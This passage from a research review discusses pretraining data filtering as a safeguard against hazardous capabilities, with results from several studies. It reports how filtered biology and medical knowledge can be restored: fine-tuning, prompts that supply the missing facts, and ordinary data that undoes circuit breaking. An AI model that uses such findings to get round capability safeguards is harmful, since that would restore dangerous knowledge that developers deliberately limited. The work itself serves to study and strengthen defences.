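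An experiment needs separate tests for onset and retention. Suppose a model given the relevant data early acquires a skill after 50 billion tokens, another model acquires it after 150 billion, and both lose half of it in later training. Early placement has then improved onset but not retention. If both models instead acquire the skill after 100 billion tokens and only the first keeps it, early placement has improved only retention. A single test at the end of training would detect the improvement in retention but miss the one in onset.

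*The Finetuner's Fallacy* advises developers to add specialised data as early as possible, but in its own experiments, a small specialised dataset worked better when introduced later in pretraining. This is probably because starting early repeats the same few documents too often.

### Filtering out a hazardous subject

Removing data can delay or prevent a capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to a hazardous area of biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stage of selected data. A milder version ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed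 there to 5.0%. A third version used the classifier in both stages. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so other text replaced what the filters removed.

The researchers tested knowledge of the hazardous subject with a multiple-choice test and a completion test. They dropped every multiple-choice question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In the completion test, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer, without showing it the options together. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

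| Filter | Hazardous subject, multiple choice | Hazardous subject, completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist first, classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the completion score to about chance, but the multiple-choice score stayed nine or ten points above chance. General performance changed little. The apparent gains with the classifier come mostly from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage, so they may reflect variation between runs. Building and applying the filters took less than 1% of the training compute.

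Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Token filtering preserved more biology ability for the same loss of medical ability. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable decline on subjects outside biology and medicine.

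Rathi and Radford also express the effect of filtering as a slowdown. Their largest token-filtered model had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, because the filtered models' medical loss improved more slowly as compute increased. The slowdown is similar to a delay in onset, but it compares average losses and doesn't show when any medical skill appeared.

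### How much training restores the capability

Anyone who can download a model can train it on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

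The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the models' pretraining tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very much. They expect good data to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that recovery can take far less data. They removed the most strongly medical documents from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens, and trained models with up to a billion parameters. The largest filtered model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the 20 billion or so tokens it had seen in pretraining. Token filtering raised the requirement only to 230,000 tokens.

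Part of the gap between these results comes from what each group measured. The unfiltered model in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison received no extra training on medical papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning the papers' style and vocabulary rather than the same medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, where style helps much less. The speed at which correct answers return is therefore better evidence than the speed at which loss falls, both for whether filtering has prevented a capability and for whether the capability has come back.

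Glarou and Jaggi also made recovery harder by training the model, once every 50 pretraining steps, to raise its loss on documents from the most medical 5% of the corpus. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about a ten-thousandth of the pretraining data. Its loss on general text barely changed, but its loss on biology questions rose somewhat more than with filtering alone.

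Developers of protein and genome models also rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), later training on excluded sequences improved some hazardous capabilities of one such model. Nobody knows how that model would have performed without the filter, so the result does not show how much the filter had limited those capabilities.

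### What a filter cannot remove

Related text can train most of what a capability needs. A model that has never read about a hazardous subject can still learn from other science how to follow technical prose, look up earlier statements and connect facts with names. In a fact-learning experiment by Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, a new network given attention patterns that had already been learned picked up facts about people without a plateau. A model trained on filtered data may already have similarly useful attention patterns, which would help explain why it can catch up so quickly.

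*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a related mathematical argument. If a developer removes every hazardous sample, the trained model is independent of those samples. But safe data can still support the hazardous task, and removing all the hazardous samples does not determine how fast the model would learn that task later.

Small amounts of data that a filter misses can also matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French even though its training data was English documents with only occasional French phrases. Filtering by document would have either missed those phrases or removed a lot of harmless English with them.

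Filtering should therefore work best for specific facts that appear in few documents, and worst for mechanisms that models can learn from many kinds of text. Induction is an extreme example of such a mechanism, because no developer could remove all repetition from natural text. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge from general tendencies such as producing toxic language. They tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that filtering did not consistently make such tendencies harder to restore.

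A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the hazardous subject, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed stored knowledge but not the ability to read and use information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts. However, no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the abstract.

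### When another shortcut takes over

A data change that suppresses one solution may strengthen another that the developer did not want. No large pretraining experiment has tested this directly, but several smaller results show how it could happen. In the grammar experiments of Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, removing the last centre-embedded sentences raised test scores. This could look like progress, but the models had only gone from applying the wrong rule to guessing.

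O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem when they added documents containing false statements about the hazardous subject. They expected this to lower the models' scores further, but in many cases the scores rose, even though false statements cannot teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the test. For example, always picking the longest option on the original multiple-choice test gives a score of 46%.

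The choice of data also shifted a model's preference between a given passage and its stored knowledge in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They selected long documents in which distant context helped most with prediction. Compared with another selection method, this raised accuracy from 40.6% to 41.1% when the instruction was to trust the passage, but lowered it from 55.9% to 55.0% when the instruction was to rely on stored knowledge. The share of facts answered correctly under both instructions went from 1.3% to 1.2%. Testing with only the first instruction would have shown an improvement. The differences are small, but together their direction suggests that the model relied a little more on the passage without learning when it should.
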